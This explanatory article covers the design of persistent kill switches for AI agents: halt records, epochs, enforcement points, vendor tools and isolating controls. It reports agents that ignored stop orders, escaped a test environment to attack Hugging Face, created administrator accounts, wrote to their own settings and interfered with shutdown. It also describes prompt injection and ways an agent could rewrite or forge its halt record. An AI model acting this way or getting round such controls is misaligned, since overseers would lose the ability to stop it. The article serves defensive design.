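# Persistent kill switches for AI agents, across restarts and domains

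## What it takes to stop an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model together with the software, tools and credentials through which it acts. Besides producing text for a person to read, as a chatbot does, an agent produces commands that other software carries out, such as deleting a file, sending an email or paying an invoice. A kill switch is a mechanism that stops this activity and keeps it stopped. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, by Lee, Kim and Park, takes the idea from industrial emergency-stop buttons and the rods that shut down a nuclear reactor. The paper lists policy texts that call for an equivalent for AI, including the EU's AI Act, a vetoed California bill and the promises AI companies made in Seoul in 2024.

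Stopping an AI agent is only partly like stopping a machine. A factory press has one motor and one power supply, but an agent consists of several programs, often on several companies' computers, and most of them keep running when one stops.

### The parts of an agent

A small web company might have a maintenance agent that keeps one of its servers patched and pays its suppliers' invoices. The agent has a shell on that server, so it can run any command its user account permits, and it pays the invoices from a blockchain wallet.

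The model, the part people usually have in mind, only takes in text and returns text, typically on a provider's machines far from the server. The runtime is an ordinary program that acts on this text. It sends the model the task and the history so far, reads the reply, executes any tool call in it, adds the result to the history and repeats. The maintenance agent's tools are the shell and a payment function. They work because the agent holds credentials: a login for the server, an access token for the company's cloud account, and the private key that signs transfers out of the wallet.

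A scheduler starts work at set times, such as a backup every night or payments every Friday. The agent may also start sub-agents, which are further runs that handle part of the job, such as checking invoices. In OpenClaw, a runtime that people install on their own computers, each sub-agent works in the background in its own session, according to OpenClaw's *Sub-agents*. Operators can set how deeply sub-agents may nest.

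### What outlives the process

Suppose the maintenance agent starts doing damage and an administrator ends the runtime's process. This stops the loop and all new requests to the model, but much else continues.

Scheduled jobs are the clearest case. OpenClaw's *Scheduled tasks* describes a scheduler that stores its jobs in a database so that they survive restarts. The jobs cannot run while OpenClaw's main process is down, but when it next starts, it reschedules overdue agent jobs. Some jobs are plain shell commands that don't use a model, so cutting off the model would not stop them. Others run when a watched command exits, so killing that command could trigger them if the main process is still running. Willison (2026) quotes a similar catch-up rule from Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, under which a task missed while the app was closed runs automatically once the user reopens it. For the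 maintenance agent, catching up like this could send Friday's payments out on Monday because somebody rebooted the server. An agent with shell access can also leave jobs with the operating system's own scheduler, which will run them even if the runtime never starts again.

Child processes are programs that another program has started. If the maintenance agent has launched a long database migration on a Linux server, killing the runtime does not by default kill the migration. It is even less likely to stop sub-agents on other machines.

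Ending an agent's process does not invalidate its credentials. A cloud token still works for anything that holds a copy, until it expires or the provider revokes it. An ordinary wallet key has no issuer who could revoke it. Once the runtime has signed a transfer and sent it to the blockchain network, the network can complete it without further contact with the server.

### What counts as a kill switch

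An agent is halted when it is no longer allowed to take actions with outside effects, and a kill switch is everything that brings about and maintains that state. Ending the agent's process is one step. The kill switch also needs a record that the agent is halted, which persists after the process ends (a halt record), and a way to block actions attempted by any remaining parts of the agent.

An enforcement point is a component that can refuse an action before it takes effect. For the maintenance agent's shell commands, this could be the server's operating system. For its payments, it could be a separate signing service that holds the wallet key. A domain is the set of actions that one enforcement point governs. The enforcement point cannot refuse an action that takes another route. In OpenClaw, for example, the approval rules for the agent's shell tool do not apply to commands that an administrator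 has put into the scheduler.

An enforcement point is fail-closed if it refuses actions whenever it cannot reach or read the control it depends on, and fail-open if it allows them. Docker, whose software runs programs in isolated containers, documents a small example of fail-closed behavior in its background sub-agents. No user is available to answer their prompts, so a tool call that would normally require approval is automatically denied.

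Several other things are also called stopping an agent. The most familiar is the model's refusal to do a task, which depends heavily on the model. Lee and colleagues built KILLBENCH, a benchmark that gives web-browsing agents harmful tasks worded to get past a model's refusals. With no other safeguard in place, agents running on GPT-5.2 completed 37.8% of these tasks without halting, and agents on Gemma4 completed 99.5%. A refusal also covers only the current request, so it leaves the maintenance agent's keys and scheduled jobs unchanged.

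An approval gate holds up one action until a person allows it, while the rest of the agent keeps running. A pause suspends the whole agent, but the agent is expected to resume, and often anyone who can start the runtime can end the pause. A kill switch should keep the agent halted, even through an ordinary restart, until someone with the authority to lift the halt does so.

KILLBENCH tests texts meant to make somebody else's agent stop. Lee and colleagues call such a text an external kill switch, because whoever uses it has no access to the agent and can only change what the agent reads. They placed a text in the second web page that each agent opened and recorded whether the agent halted on reading it, before taking any harmful action. Three of the texts were a blunt order to stop, a legal notice citing computer-misuse statutes, and a string of characters optimised against a different model.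 The fourth, AutoGuard, came from an automated search for wording that leads a model to conclude that its task is illegitimate.

Excluding runs in which the model had already refused, AutoGuard stopped 47.1% of runs on average, the blunt order 46.3%, the legal notice 22.6% and the optimised string 3.7%. Results varied widely. AutoGuard reached 98.1% with Grok-4.3 in agents that also work from images, while the mean for Gemma4 across all four texts was 8.9%. When the operator had told the agent beforehand to ignore such texts, AutoGuard's success with Grok-4.3 fell from 71.3% of all runs to 31.1%.

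The texts also stopped agents that were doing nothing wrong. In the paper's words, such a text "stops whatever agent reads it". On 250 harmless tasks, an agent on GPT-5.2 completed 78.7% with clean pages, 22.0% with pages containing AutoGuard, and 0.8% with pages containing the order to stop.

Even the halting rates are upper bounds, because the set-up guaranteed that any agent that had not already refused would see the text. Each figure also comes from a single run. Lee and colleagues tested only web agents and did not test shutdown by the model's provider or controls on tool calls. The results are therefore discouraging for a website owner dealing with someone else's agent, but they have little bearing on the web company in the example, which owns its runtime and wallet and does not need the model to comply.

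### Two incidents from 2026

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, lost control of an OpenClaw assistant running on a Mac mini. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports that Yue had tried the assistant on a test inbox for weeks before giving it access to her real one. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. The real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the runtime compresses the earlier conversation to fit the model's input limit. Her approval requirement existed only as a sentence in the model's input, and it was lost during compaction.

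A Meta AI director messaged her AI assistant from her phone at 6:00 PM to ask what it was doing, as shown in a screenshot reproduced by Willison (2026). A minute later she wrote "Do not do that", then "Stop don't do anything", and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The assistant kept issuing deletion commands. The deletions ended only when she ran to the computer and "killed all the processes on the host", as IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her.

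All these accounts rely on Yue's own posts, but they disagree about the damage. Goldman reports that the assistant deleted the entire inbox, while Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that it deleted a large part. One command in the screenshot targeted everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of mail to keep. The order of events is undisputed, and it makes the incident a fairly clear case of a stop order going to the wrong component, because her messages reached the assistant as more conversation. According to the Openclaw Newsletter, OpenClaw version 2026.2.24 added "stop openclaw" and similar phrases to the shortcuts that abort a run. Such a shortcut lets the runtime act on the words itself, however the model would have replied, though stop commands in runtimes can fail in other ways.

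Killing the processes was enough for Yue because everything that was acting ran on one machine that Yue could reach quickly. That was not the case in July, when agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability, with reduced safeguards, got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never meant to release. The research institute METR counted roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face directly and about 1,200 that exchanged messages and files on an improvised message board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

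OpenAI had earlier chances to stop the agents. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged their activity, and on-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue, a decision that features prominently in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 5 July, after an outage, responders revoked the agents' credentials and took offline the internal software-package service that hosted the message board. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents were back on the internet with a new message board. According to OpenAI's technical report, the leaders who handled the outage did not know what the board was or why it mattered. Their clean-up interrupted the agents, but nobody had decided that these agents should stay stopped.

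Hugging Face could not end the agents because they ran on someone else's computers, and the company did not yet know whose. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff closed the flaw that had let the intruder in, removed the intruder from the affected systems, rebuilt the compromised machines, and revoked and replaced the credentials involved. Each of these steps denied the agents access at a point Hugging Face controlled, and none depended on finding the agents' owner. When OpenAI later got in touch to have stolen credentials revoked, it learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them (Willison, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, 2026).

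OpenAI's own shutdown began after another alert on 19 July, when responders stopped the active runs of the evaluation. In the first hours of 20 July they also terminated six pods (groups of containers) that the agents had created, disabled 311 repositories that had served as the message board, and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. The same day they blocked the evaluation from running anywhere and cut off outbound network access for everything in that research environment. By 23 July staff reported that all work involving the model's family had shut down, and they had locked away the weights, the files of numbers that make up a model. On 25 July OpenAI ended all training and use of the model and its derivatives. On 29 July one more saved version from the same family, which had little traffic, turned out to be still running, and staff shut it down.

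Stopping the evaluation runs corresponded to killing the processes on Yue's Mac mini. The other steps dealt with what the runs had left behind or what could have restarted them. There is little evidence for this account of the shutdown besides OpenAI's own statements. CrowdStrike, a security firm that OpenAI engaged, helped to validate key findings, but the independent review by METR and Redwood Research covered only 7 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026), before the shutdown began.

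The web company would face the same difficulties on a smaller scale. After its administrator kills the runtime, the halt may not last if the server reboots overnight or a colleague who hasn't heard about it starts the agent again. The wallet key may sit with a signing service that has no connection to the server, so a halt declared on the server may not reach the wallet or every other domain in which the agent can act. It is also unclear what happens to actions already under way, since the migration was half finished and a supplier's payment was signed but not yet confirmed when the order to stop arrived.

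## Making a halt survive restarts

When the web company's administrator kills the maintenance agent's runtime, the operating system sends a signal that ends one process. The signal is an event that affects a process already running, not one that starts a second later. Lee and colleagues also define an AI kill switch as an event, one that halts a task in progress before any harmful action completes. That is enough for a benchmark in which each run ends when the agent stops, but an agent on a server can start again.

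A halt record, such as "maintenance agent: halted", is a state that stays in place until someone changes it, so a program that starts next week can still read it. A halt is persistent if, after any restart, the agent takes no action with outside effect until some component has read the halt record and found it clear. The component must read the record after the restart, because an earlier value may be out of date. "Restart" here means any way the agent can start acting again, including as a second copy on another machine. Before the record is found clear, the runtime may start and show a status page, as long as it does nothing else.

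### Where restarts come from

A service supervisor is a program that restarts another program when it exits. Docker does this if the operator has set a restart policy. In *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget*, Mastouri, Ksontini and Barrak (2026) studied 433 open-source agent systems that use the LangGraph framework and run in containers. To imitate a crash, they sent the kill signal directly to the server process, because Docker treats its own kill command as a user's decision to stop and skips the restart policy. So when a restart policy is set, the agent may come back moments later if an administrator kills the process directly, but not if the administrator uses Docker's command.

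Mastouri and colleagues count it as a defect when a server stays down after a crash, and they found this defect in six of the seven deployments of LangGraph's production server that they could judge. It is a defect for most software, but it happens to help when somebody wants an agent to stay stopped. Fixing it without adding a halt record makes killing the process a less effective way to stop the agent.

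Container orchestrators such as Kubernetes go further and replace a container with a fresh one. The old container's own files disappear, and only data on external volumes remains.

The runtime may also resume from a checkpoint, a saved copy of a run's progress. Mastouri and colleagues interrupted runs on two systems with LangGraph's production server. The runs resumed by themselves and finished 10 to 221 seconds later, after repeating the interrupted step. But of 61 systems that ran agents in the background without that server, 54 had no mechanism for resuming an interrupted run.

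Scheduled jobs can start new runs long after the first has ended. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, describes a variant in which a program starts a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent, so stopping the agent triggers the task. Lu recommends disabling the task before stopping the agent.

People trigger the remaining restarts, often without knowing about the halt. One colleague might restore last night's backup to repair what the agent damaged, while another might start a copy of the agent on a different machine to find out why the payments have stopped.

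Where the halt is stored determines which of these restarts defeat it:

| Restart | Flag in the runtime's memory | File on the same disk | Record in an outside service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor restarts the process | Lost | Kept | Kept |
| Orchestrator replaces the container | Lost | Lost, unless it is on an outside volume | Kept |
| Scheduled job starts a new process | Invisible to the new process | Kept, but only works if the job reads it | Kept, but only works if the job reads it |
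| Runtime resumes a checkpoint | Lost, or overwritten with the saved value | Kept, unless the checkpoint includes the file | Kept |
| Someone restores a backup | Lost | Replaced by an older version | Kept, unless the backup covers the service too |
| Someone starts a copy elsewhere | Absent | Absent | Kept, but only works if the copy reads it and the record covers the copy |

Losing stored state this way is common. Of the 433 systems, 265 needed to keep state between requests, such as conversations or paused runs. Mastouri and colleagues judged from the code that 37.4% of these would lose it on a restart and 41.5% when the container was replaced. They did not look at halt records, and their sample covers a single framework, but a halt flag stored next to the conversation history would presumably be lost in the same way. That would be worse than losing the work in a paused run, because the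 halted agent would start running again.

### Writing and reading the record

A crash in the middle of a write must not leave half a record. The switch writes the new contents to a temporary file, forces that file onto the disk, renames it over the old record and then forces the directory onto the disk. The rename is atomic, so a reader finds either the whole old record or the whole new one. The switch forces the data onto the disk because operating systems hold recent writes in memory for a while, and a power cut would erase them. The switch should end the runtime only after all these steps. If it ended the runtime first, a supervisor could restart the runtime before the halt was recorded, and the runtime would find a clear record.

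At boot, the runtime has to read the halt record before it does anything else. OpenClaw, for example, reschedules overdue agent jobs when it starts, so a check that runs after the scheduler loads could come too late.

A check at boot is not enough, because a halt can also arrive while the agent is running, and because permissions can go stale between loading and use. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) is about this second problem. It tests whether the parts of a runtime that use recovered state still hold valid state after a recovery, and one of its cases is a permission waiting in a queue. The agent's actions therefore each need a fresh check immediately beforehand. (A short gap between the check and the effect remains, which matters for actions already under way.)

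The check before each action belongs at the enforcement point. If only the runtime performs it, a shell command that the agent has scheduled through the operating system will run unchecked.

The enforcement point should also fail closed, treating a missing or unreadable record as a halt. Whoever installs the agent must then create an explicit "clear" record before it can run. A disk fault or network outage can also stop a healthy agent. For the web company, that would mean late patches and some annoyed suppliers, which is probably better than an agent that was told to halt but still has a working wallet key.

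A restored backup gets past all of these precautions because the old record is present and intact, and it shows no halt. Signing the record doesn't help, since the old signature is genuine. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) describes this as a problem of anti-rollback security, which is concerned with whether someone has illegitimately returned protected state to an "authentic but stale" version.

The switch detects a stale record using the halt epoch, a number that increases with every halt and every reset. It stores this number both in the record and somewhere that restoring the server does not affect, such as a small service on another machine. If the two numbers differ, the agent stays halted.

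The switch has to raise the outside number before it writes the record. If it wrote the record first and then crashed, the outside number would still be the old one, so a backup from before the halt would match it and the agent would start. If it raises the number first and then crashes, the numbers don't match and the agent is already halted.

In pseudocode, the whole procedure is short:

```
may_act():
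    record = read the halt record
    latest = read the epoch kept outside the server
    if either read fails, or the record is malformed: return NO
    if record.epoch != latest:                        return NO
    if record.state != "clear":                       return NO
    return YES

at boot:
    if may_act() is NO: show "halted" and load nothing else
    otherwise: load the scheduler, checkpoints and tools

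before each action, at the enforcement point:
    if may_act() is NO: refuse the action
```

### A crash and a restored snapshot

Suppose the maintenance agent's record reads "clear, epoch 6" when the server takes its nightly snapshot at 2 a.m. on Tuesday. That afternoon the agent starts deleting the wrong files, and the administrator triggers the switch. The switch raises the outside epoch to 7, writes "halted, epoch 7" to the disk and kills the runtime.

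The supervisor treats this as a crash and restarts the runtime five seconds later. The runtime reads the record, shows that it is halted and loads nothing else. Friday's payments are still in the scheduler's database, but they do not go out.

On Wednesday a colleague restores Tuesday's snapshot to get the deleted files back. The record on the disk is "clear, epoch 6" again. If the agent checked only this file, it would resume work. But the outside epoch is still 7, so the agent stays halted.

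The comparison can also stop an agent that nobody wants stopped. If the administrator lifts the halt, raising the epoch to 8, and somebody later restores a snapshot taken before the lift, the epochs will differ. The agent then will not start until someone with authority issues a new record, which is a fairly small nuisance.

A snapshot brings back more than the halt record. *ACRFence* (2026) tested what happens when an agent performs an irreversible action, such as a payment, and is then restored to a checkpoint from before the action. The test agent, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code running on the model Qwen3-32B, repeated the action in all 10 trials with a restore and in none of the 10 without one. A repeated payment can carry a new reference number, so a check for duplicate references would miss it. The paper also describes an employee who rewinds an agent to just after it received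 an approval, to reuse a single-use authorisation. The paper's rule is that used credentials must remain unusable after a restore.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over long periods, likewise warns that recovery can repeat a payment or bring back a revoked permission. Only 27 of the 435 works it covers expose any rollback mechanism, so there is little research on recovering safely.

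The maintenance agent cannot act on its restored checkpoint while the halt is in force. But the checkpoint remains after someone lifts the halt, and it may contain the plan that caused the trouble. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) points out that a snapshot can be technically consistent and still hold a plan whose assumptions no longer apply. Lu therefore requires a checked configuration and a review of any saved state before a restart.

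### What the record names

A halt record also has to identify the right target, or it is useless even if it survives every restart. Two cases show how ways of identifying the target differ. In the first, a colleague copies the maintenance agent to another server and starts it under the name "maintenance-2". In the second, the maintenance agent has started a sub-agent to check invoices.

Identifying the target of a halt by its process number is the weakest choice. The renamed copy is a new process with a new number, and so is a sub-agent that runs separately. After a reboot, the operating system may give the old number to an unrelated program. The program can also change while the number stays the same. *Quine* (2026), a design that runs agents as ordinary Unix processes, lets an agent replace its program and clear its conversation while keeping its process number. An agent can do this when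 it is about to run out of room in the model's input.

A session (one continuing conversation with its history) is hardly better, because the copy opens a new one, and in OpenClaw each sub-agent has its own. Sessions are also a poor place to store a restriction. According to *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), coding agents that resumed a session did not inherit its permission mode, although scheduled tasks persisted, and a forged entry in the saved transcript loaded as a user message. A halt stored as a session setting could disappear in the same way, and one stored as a line in the transcript would be open to forgery.

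If an agent's identity is only a name in a configuration file, a copy renamed "maintenance-2" gets past the halt. It works better if the enforcement points refuse every agent that is not on an approved list, because they then refuse the renamed copy too. The record covers sub-agents only if something has noted which agent started them. To track this, Lu proposes a log of all the work that each agent starts or delegates, which the agents cannot modify. Where such a log is incomplete, Lu notes, a shutdown may have to interrupt unrelated tasks as well.

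A halt tied to a credential is harder to evade by renaming the agent. If the signing service refuses to use the wallet key, it refuses for every program, so the copy and the sub-agent both fail. But a copy with a different key carries on, and any legitimate program that shares the blocked key stops.

A halt on an account, such as the cloud account or the server login, usually covers several credentials at once, including ones issued after the halt, so it affects even more bystanders. It doesn't cover any new accounts the agent creates. OpenAI's agents, for example, made themselves 22 administrator accounts.

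Blocking the model stops every agent that depends on it, including sub-agents, whatever the agents are called. It doesn't stop a copy of an agent that has switched to another model.

None of these choices handles both cases well. For the web company, a sensible record would name the maintenance agent, so that people know what they have halted, and list its credentials, accounts and known sub-agents. The enforcement points would then check the entries they can verify themselves, such as the key or the login, and ignore any name the program reports.

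### HUMMBL's file-based switch

HUMMBL, which describes itself as "a solo operation", publishes a Python package of controls for AI agents, including a kill switch that keeps its state in a single file. According to HUMMBL's *Kill Switch*, that state persists through crashes, restarts and reboots until someone explicitly clears it.

The switch has four modes. "Disengaged" is normal operation. "Halt noncritical" pauses all tasks except those on a list of critical ones, so it is a partial pause and not a halt in the sense used here. "Halt all" blocks every agent action, and "emergency" also sends alerts and saves a snapshot of the state. HUMMBL claims that changing the mode stops a whole fleet of agents in under two seconds.

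Several parts of the design are sound. The switch replaces the file by an atomic rename. By default it requires an HMAC, a checksum made with a secret key, so a reader can detect changes made by anyone who lacks the key. The mode applies to everything that reads the file, so a renamed copy of an agent is still halted if it reads the same file.

A halt saved to a file can still fail if code doesn't check the file or can't find it. HUMMBL's *Quickstart* advises that every agent action should check the switch before executing. This leaves the check to whoever writes the agent's code, and a database migration or shell job without the check will keep running. The HUMMBL reference says the file's default location is a folder called `_state` in the current directory. A scheduled job that starts in a different directory would look for a different file, and in a container the folder would be deleted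 with the container unless the operator had put it on a volume.

Much then depends on how the switch treats a missing or invalid file, which HUMMBL's reference for the switch does not specify. HUMMBL advertises editing the file as one way for an operator to halt the fleet, but a hand-edited file would normally lack a valid HMAC. The edit works if the switch treats an invalid file as halted, but if it treats one as disengaged, the edit does nothing or possibly lifts a halt already in force. Anyone who adopts the package should test this first.

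The documented interface also has no epoch, so an old file restored from a backup would presumably pass verification, because its HMAC is genuine. HUMMBL logs each halt and release in an append-only file. That log could expose the restored copy if the log were stored elsewhere, but the example code puts it in the same folder. In another example, one agent, "ops-agent-1", both triggers and releases the halt, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that no agent can override the switch.

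All of this comes from the developer's own documentation. The package has 546 tests in version 0.4.0 and 1,019 in a later release, but these cover all of its modules, not just the switch, and don't replace an outside trial of the switch.

### CrowdStrike's AI Kill Switch

CrowdStrike, the security firm that helped validate OpenAI's findings about the Hugging Face incident, announced the AI Kill Switch on 3 November 2026 as part of Falcon Guardian, which monitors a company's AI agents. The Indian Express' *Crowdstrike gives enterprises an ‘off switch’ for misbehaving AI agents* quotes CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, as saying that the companies building agents "never had the off button, and now they do".

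According to CrowdStrike's press release, an authorised administrator can terminate a running agent, keep it from launching again on a chosen computer or group of computers, and cut off its access to the corporate network. The product also logs each of these actions. The release describes the switch as "available today" but adds that termination works "first at the Gateway, and soon on the endpoint". The endpoint is the computer on which the agent runs. The gateway, a server through which a company routes its traffic to AI models, was still in pre-beta at the beginning of September, according to SiliconANGLE.

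CrowdStrike's product page, *Falcon Guardian*, is more specific about what customers have now. At the end of November, it described the switch as a way to cut off access to designated AI models and providers at the gateway. It listed enforcement by agent type and coverage of Linux, Kubernetes and cloud workloads as "coming soon". DQ Channels also reports that termination on the endpoint is planned. The status of the relaunch block is less clear, because the press release presents it as part of the available product but the product page's description of the switch does not mention it.

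As shipped, the halt applies to a model or a provider. It should survive restarts because the rule sits at the gateway, so rebooting the agent's server or restoring it from a snapshot would not clear it. If the web company cut off the maintenance agent's provider, the renamed copy and the sub-agents would lose their model too, if their traffic went through the gateway. So would every other agent in the company that used that provider. The nightly backup and the half-finished migration would continue, because neither needs a model. The planned endpoint controls might stop them, but if the company's server runs Linux, it would also have to wait for Linux coverage.

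The relaunch block, as announced, applies to a computer or group of computers, so a copy of the maintenance agent on a machine outside the group would presumably still start. A separate Falcon Guardian function could help by identifying and disabling agents that the company has not approved, according to SC Media's *CrowdStrike unveils Falcon Guardian to secure AI agents* (2026). But Falcon Guardian's sensor inventories agents on Windows and macOS, and the copy would more likely be on another server.

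Other vendors advertise finer control. TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* mentions products from Straiker and JetStream Security that can disable individual agents. The press accounts of CrowdStrike's launch mostly restate the company's announcement, and none reports an independent test.

Ariel Parnes of Mitiga, another security company, objected in Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents* that the hard part is "knowing which one to stop, in time". Cutting off a whole provider partly avoids that problem, because an administrator who can't tell which agent is misbehaving can stop every agent that uses that provider. Once the switch works by type of agent, the administrator will have to know which type to stop.

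## Keeping the switch out of the agent's reach

The maintenance agent has a shell on the server that stores its halt record file. If its account can write to that file, the agent can change "halted" to "clear" with one command. A halted agent shouldn't be able to run that command, but a running agent can prepare for a later halt. It could schedule an operating system job that rewrites the file every minute, or edit the script that reads the file so that it always reports "clear". An agent told to keep the backups running might do any of this without bad intentions, because it found that a file was blocking them.

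### The argument for outside placement

The case for keeping the switch somewhere else is short:

1. An agent can be misled, or can act against its instructions.
2. Whatever the agent's own processes can write, the agent can change.
3. So the halt record, and the check that reads it, must lie outside everything those processes can write.

Agents are easy to mislead because the model receives its instructions in the same input as web pages, emails and files that other people wrote. Anyone who controls that text can add instructions to it, an attack called prompt injection. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) describes a coding agent that finds shell commands in a project's README file and runs them as part of its analysis. The commands inherit the access keys in the agent's environment and send them to an attacker.

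Agents also overstep their limits without an attacker. NVIDIA, which sells hardware and software for running agents, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute all reported agents operating beyond their intended boundaries within a few weeks in the summer of 2026. *The Unfireable Safety Kernel* (Dobrin and Chmiel, 2026) cites tests in which models interfered with their own shutdown. Such behavior matters even if it is rare, because an administrator will mostly use a kill switch on an agent that has already gone wrong.

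Deployed agents can often write to their own controls. *Ring-0 by Default* tested the coding agents Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. With approval prompts switched off, each wrote to its own settings file in all five runs, and Gemini CLI also did so in a more restricted mode. The experiment did not check whether the agents then adopted the new settings. Codex CLI can have a second model review an action before it runs, but it stores the verdict in a file that the agent can write to.

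"Write" has to include indirect routes. The agent must not be able to change the program that performs the check, that program's configuration, or the epoch kept on another machine. If the maintenance agent's cloud token lets it administer that machine, it can change the epoch.

An agent can safely read the switch's record, but not the secret that protects it. HUMMBL's switch, for example, protects its file with an HMAC, and any program that can check an HMAC can also produce one, because both operations use the same key. If the agent's runtime does the checking, the agent may be able to find the key and forge a valid "disengaged" record. In *Ring-0 by Default*'s tests, a process could read the environment variables, including secrets, of any other process run by the same user. A public-key signature avoids this problem, since the key that checks a signature cannot make one.

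A rule in the prompt is also within the agent's reach. *Ring-0 by Default* applies an old test from operating-system security, which requires a check to be impossible to bypass, impossible for the program it governs to modify, and simple enough to verify. Prompt rules fail all three requirements. The model may ignore them, injected text may override them, and nobody can establish their effect in advance. Summer Yue's instruction to do nothing without her approval failed because her runtime dropped it to save space.

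### Four properties and the failures they exclude

Dobrin and Chmiel assume that the agent will not cooperate, and from this they derive four properties that a control over it needs. They use "kernel" to mean a separate program that must authorise each consequential action, rather than in its usual sense of the core of an operating system.

The control must run in a separate process, and the agent must have no write access to the control's code, configuration, decision logic or stored state. Otherwise, the agent could rewrite the check. For example, a running Python program can replace functions in the libraries it has loaded, so an agent could swap a guardrail in its own process for one that approves everything.

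The control must also sit on the only path between the agent and the action, so that the agent can't bypass it, and must allow or block the action before it takes effect. Dobrin and Chmiel contrast their kernel with Galileo Agent Control, in which developers attach a check to individual functions in the agent's code, so any function without the check runs ungoverned. They add that Galileo's launch material described an agent that got past a check on its output by performing the same action through a different tool.

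The control has to fail closed both for single requests and for the system as a whole. For a single request, an answer with an invalid signature also counts as a refusal. At the system level, the agent does not start without a working control, as with the boot check on the halt record, and it stops acting if the control disappears later. Otherwise an outage would act as permission, and an agent that could not alter the control might still free itself by crashing it. In the kernel's reference deployment, the service supervisor's settings let the agent run only while the kernel is running, so those settings also have to be out of the agent's reach.

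The last property is signed evidence held outside the agent's side of the system. Every action the kernel allows adds an entry to an append-only log, and the chain of entries must be signed with a key that the kernel does not hold. If an attacker takes over the kernel and makes it approve everything, the signature doesn't prevent the bad approvals, but anyone with the operator's public key can detect them. For the web company, an approved payment dated after the halt would be a clear sign that the switch had failed.

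Dobrin and Chmiel's contribution is to require all four together for AI agents and to build a system that has them. They do not present the four as new security ideas.

### How the kernel performed

The test system is a deterministic world model, a program that proposes and applies changes to its own components. The test ran in a copy of its production installation, where an adversary built to escape repeatedly tried to rewrite a protected core that included the policy, the kernel and the list of permitted connections. The adversary mixed these attempts with harmless improvements to other parts.

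Of 1,000 self-modifications, the kernel refused the 704 that targeted the core and allowed the other 296. Dobrin and Chmiel then engaged the kill switch by setting the system's permitted level of autonomy to zero, and the kernel refused a further 300 modifications. It would otherwise have allowed 91 of these, which were harmless, so the switch acted as a halt and not just as a stricter filter. In a separate campaign of 6,240 authorisation requests, many with forged or replayed approvals, the kernel let none through improperly. While the kill switch was on, the kernel refused even a genuine instruction from the operator.

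Dobrin and Chmiel state several limits. The results cover only the classes of attack they tried. The run did not confirm that a change the kernel had authorised would persist. An attacker can stop the agent's work by overloading the kernel, because the system fails closed. An operator who misuses the signing key can approve anything, and the log makes this detectable but does not prevent it. Both also work for ARYA Labs, which makes the kernel, and they had not yet commissioned an outside team to attack it.

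The test also doesn't show whether an agent could bypass the kernel, which is the most direct concern with the maintenance agent. All 1,000 attempts went through the kernel, so the counts cover only its decisions. Dobrin and Chmiel also assumed, without testing it, that the adversary could not read the operator's key or write to the environment of the helper program that stores the policy. For an agent with a shell on the same server, that assumption is much of what would need to be shown.

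A machine-checked proof supports part of the fail-closed claim. It covers every input to a small function in the client library that contacts the kernel. The function refuses calls while the kernel is failing. Dobrin and Chmiel tested the signature, logging and policy code but did not prove it correct.

### Comparing placements

Outside the agent's reach can mean several places, and they differ in what the operator has to trust:

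| Where the switch sits | What the operator must trust | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| In the agent's own process | The agent | The agent skips or overwrites the check |
| Under another account on the same machine | The operating system and every program with administrator rights | The agent gains administrator rights |
| On another machine | That machine, its administrators and the network rules that force traffic through it | The agent holds a credential for that machine, or finds another route |
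| In an attested confidential virtual machine | The processor, its firmware and the software in the switch's own virtual machine | A flaw in any of these, or an old copy of the switch's disk |

A check in the agent's own process takes little effort to add and catches unintentional mistakes, but it doesn't protect against an agent that works around it.

Running the agent under a separate account is the smallest real improvement. In *Permission Denied* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents under restrictions, the agent runs as an ordinary user that cannot regain administrator rights, it can write only to a small workspace, and its network traffic goes through a proxy it cannot reconfigure. *Steerability via constraints* (2026) ties a network rule to the agent's account, so the rule holds whatever the agent does inside its sandbox. The design does not try to protect against someone who controls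 the machine's administrator account.

This is awkward for the maintenance agent, because its job is to patch the server. On Linux, installing a package normally runs its scripts with administrator rights, so an agent allowed to install any package can give itself those rights. The web company could provide a helper program that installs only approved updates. Otherwise, the agent can reach anything on the server, including a halt record that belongs to another account.

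Storing the record on another machine keeps it safe even if the agent has full control of its own server. The company then has to ensure that none of the agent's credentials give access to the second machine. It also needs enforcement points that check with that machine before allowing an action.

NVIDIA (2026) has published a reference design that puts the separate computer inside the data centre's hardware. A monitor called Sentry runs on a BlueField-4, a processor that handles a server's network traffic, and sits on the server's only path to the model. According to Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026), Sentry can quarantine and stop an agent that tries to cross its software boundary, but it requires supported hardware. These are the vendor's claims. As with CrowdStrike's gateway, cutting the path to the model would leave plain shell jobs running.

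A virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer but shares hardware with others, does not reliably contain an agent. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) cites cases in which agents escaped from containers and virtual machines through misconfigurations and software bugs. An agent that reaches the host machine could then tamper with a switch in another virtual machine on that host.

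Airlock runs the agent, its tools and its sub-agents in one confidential virtual machine, and the supervisor that enforces the policy in another. The processor protects the memory of a confidential virtual machine even from the host's operating system. The agent's machine has no network connection or disk of its own. Instead, it has a socket device and a file-system device, and the supervisor's machine serves both.

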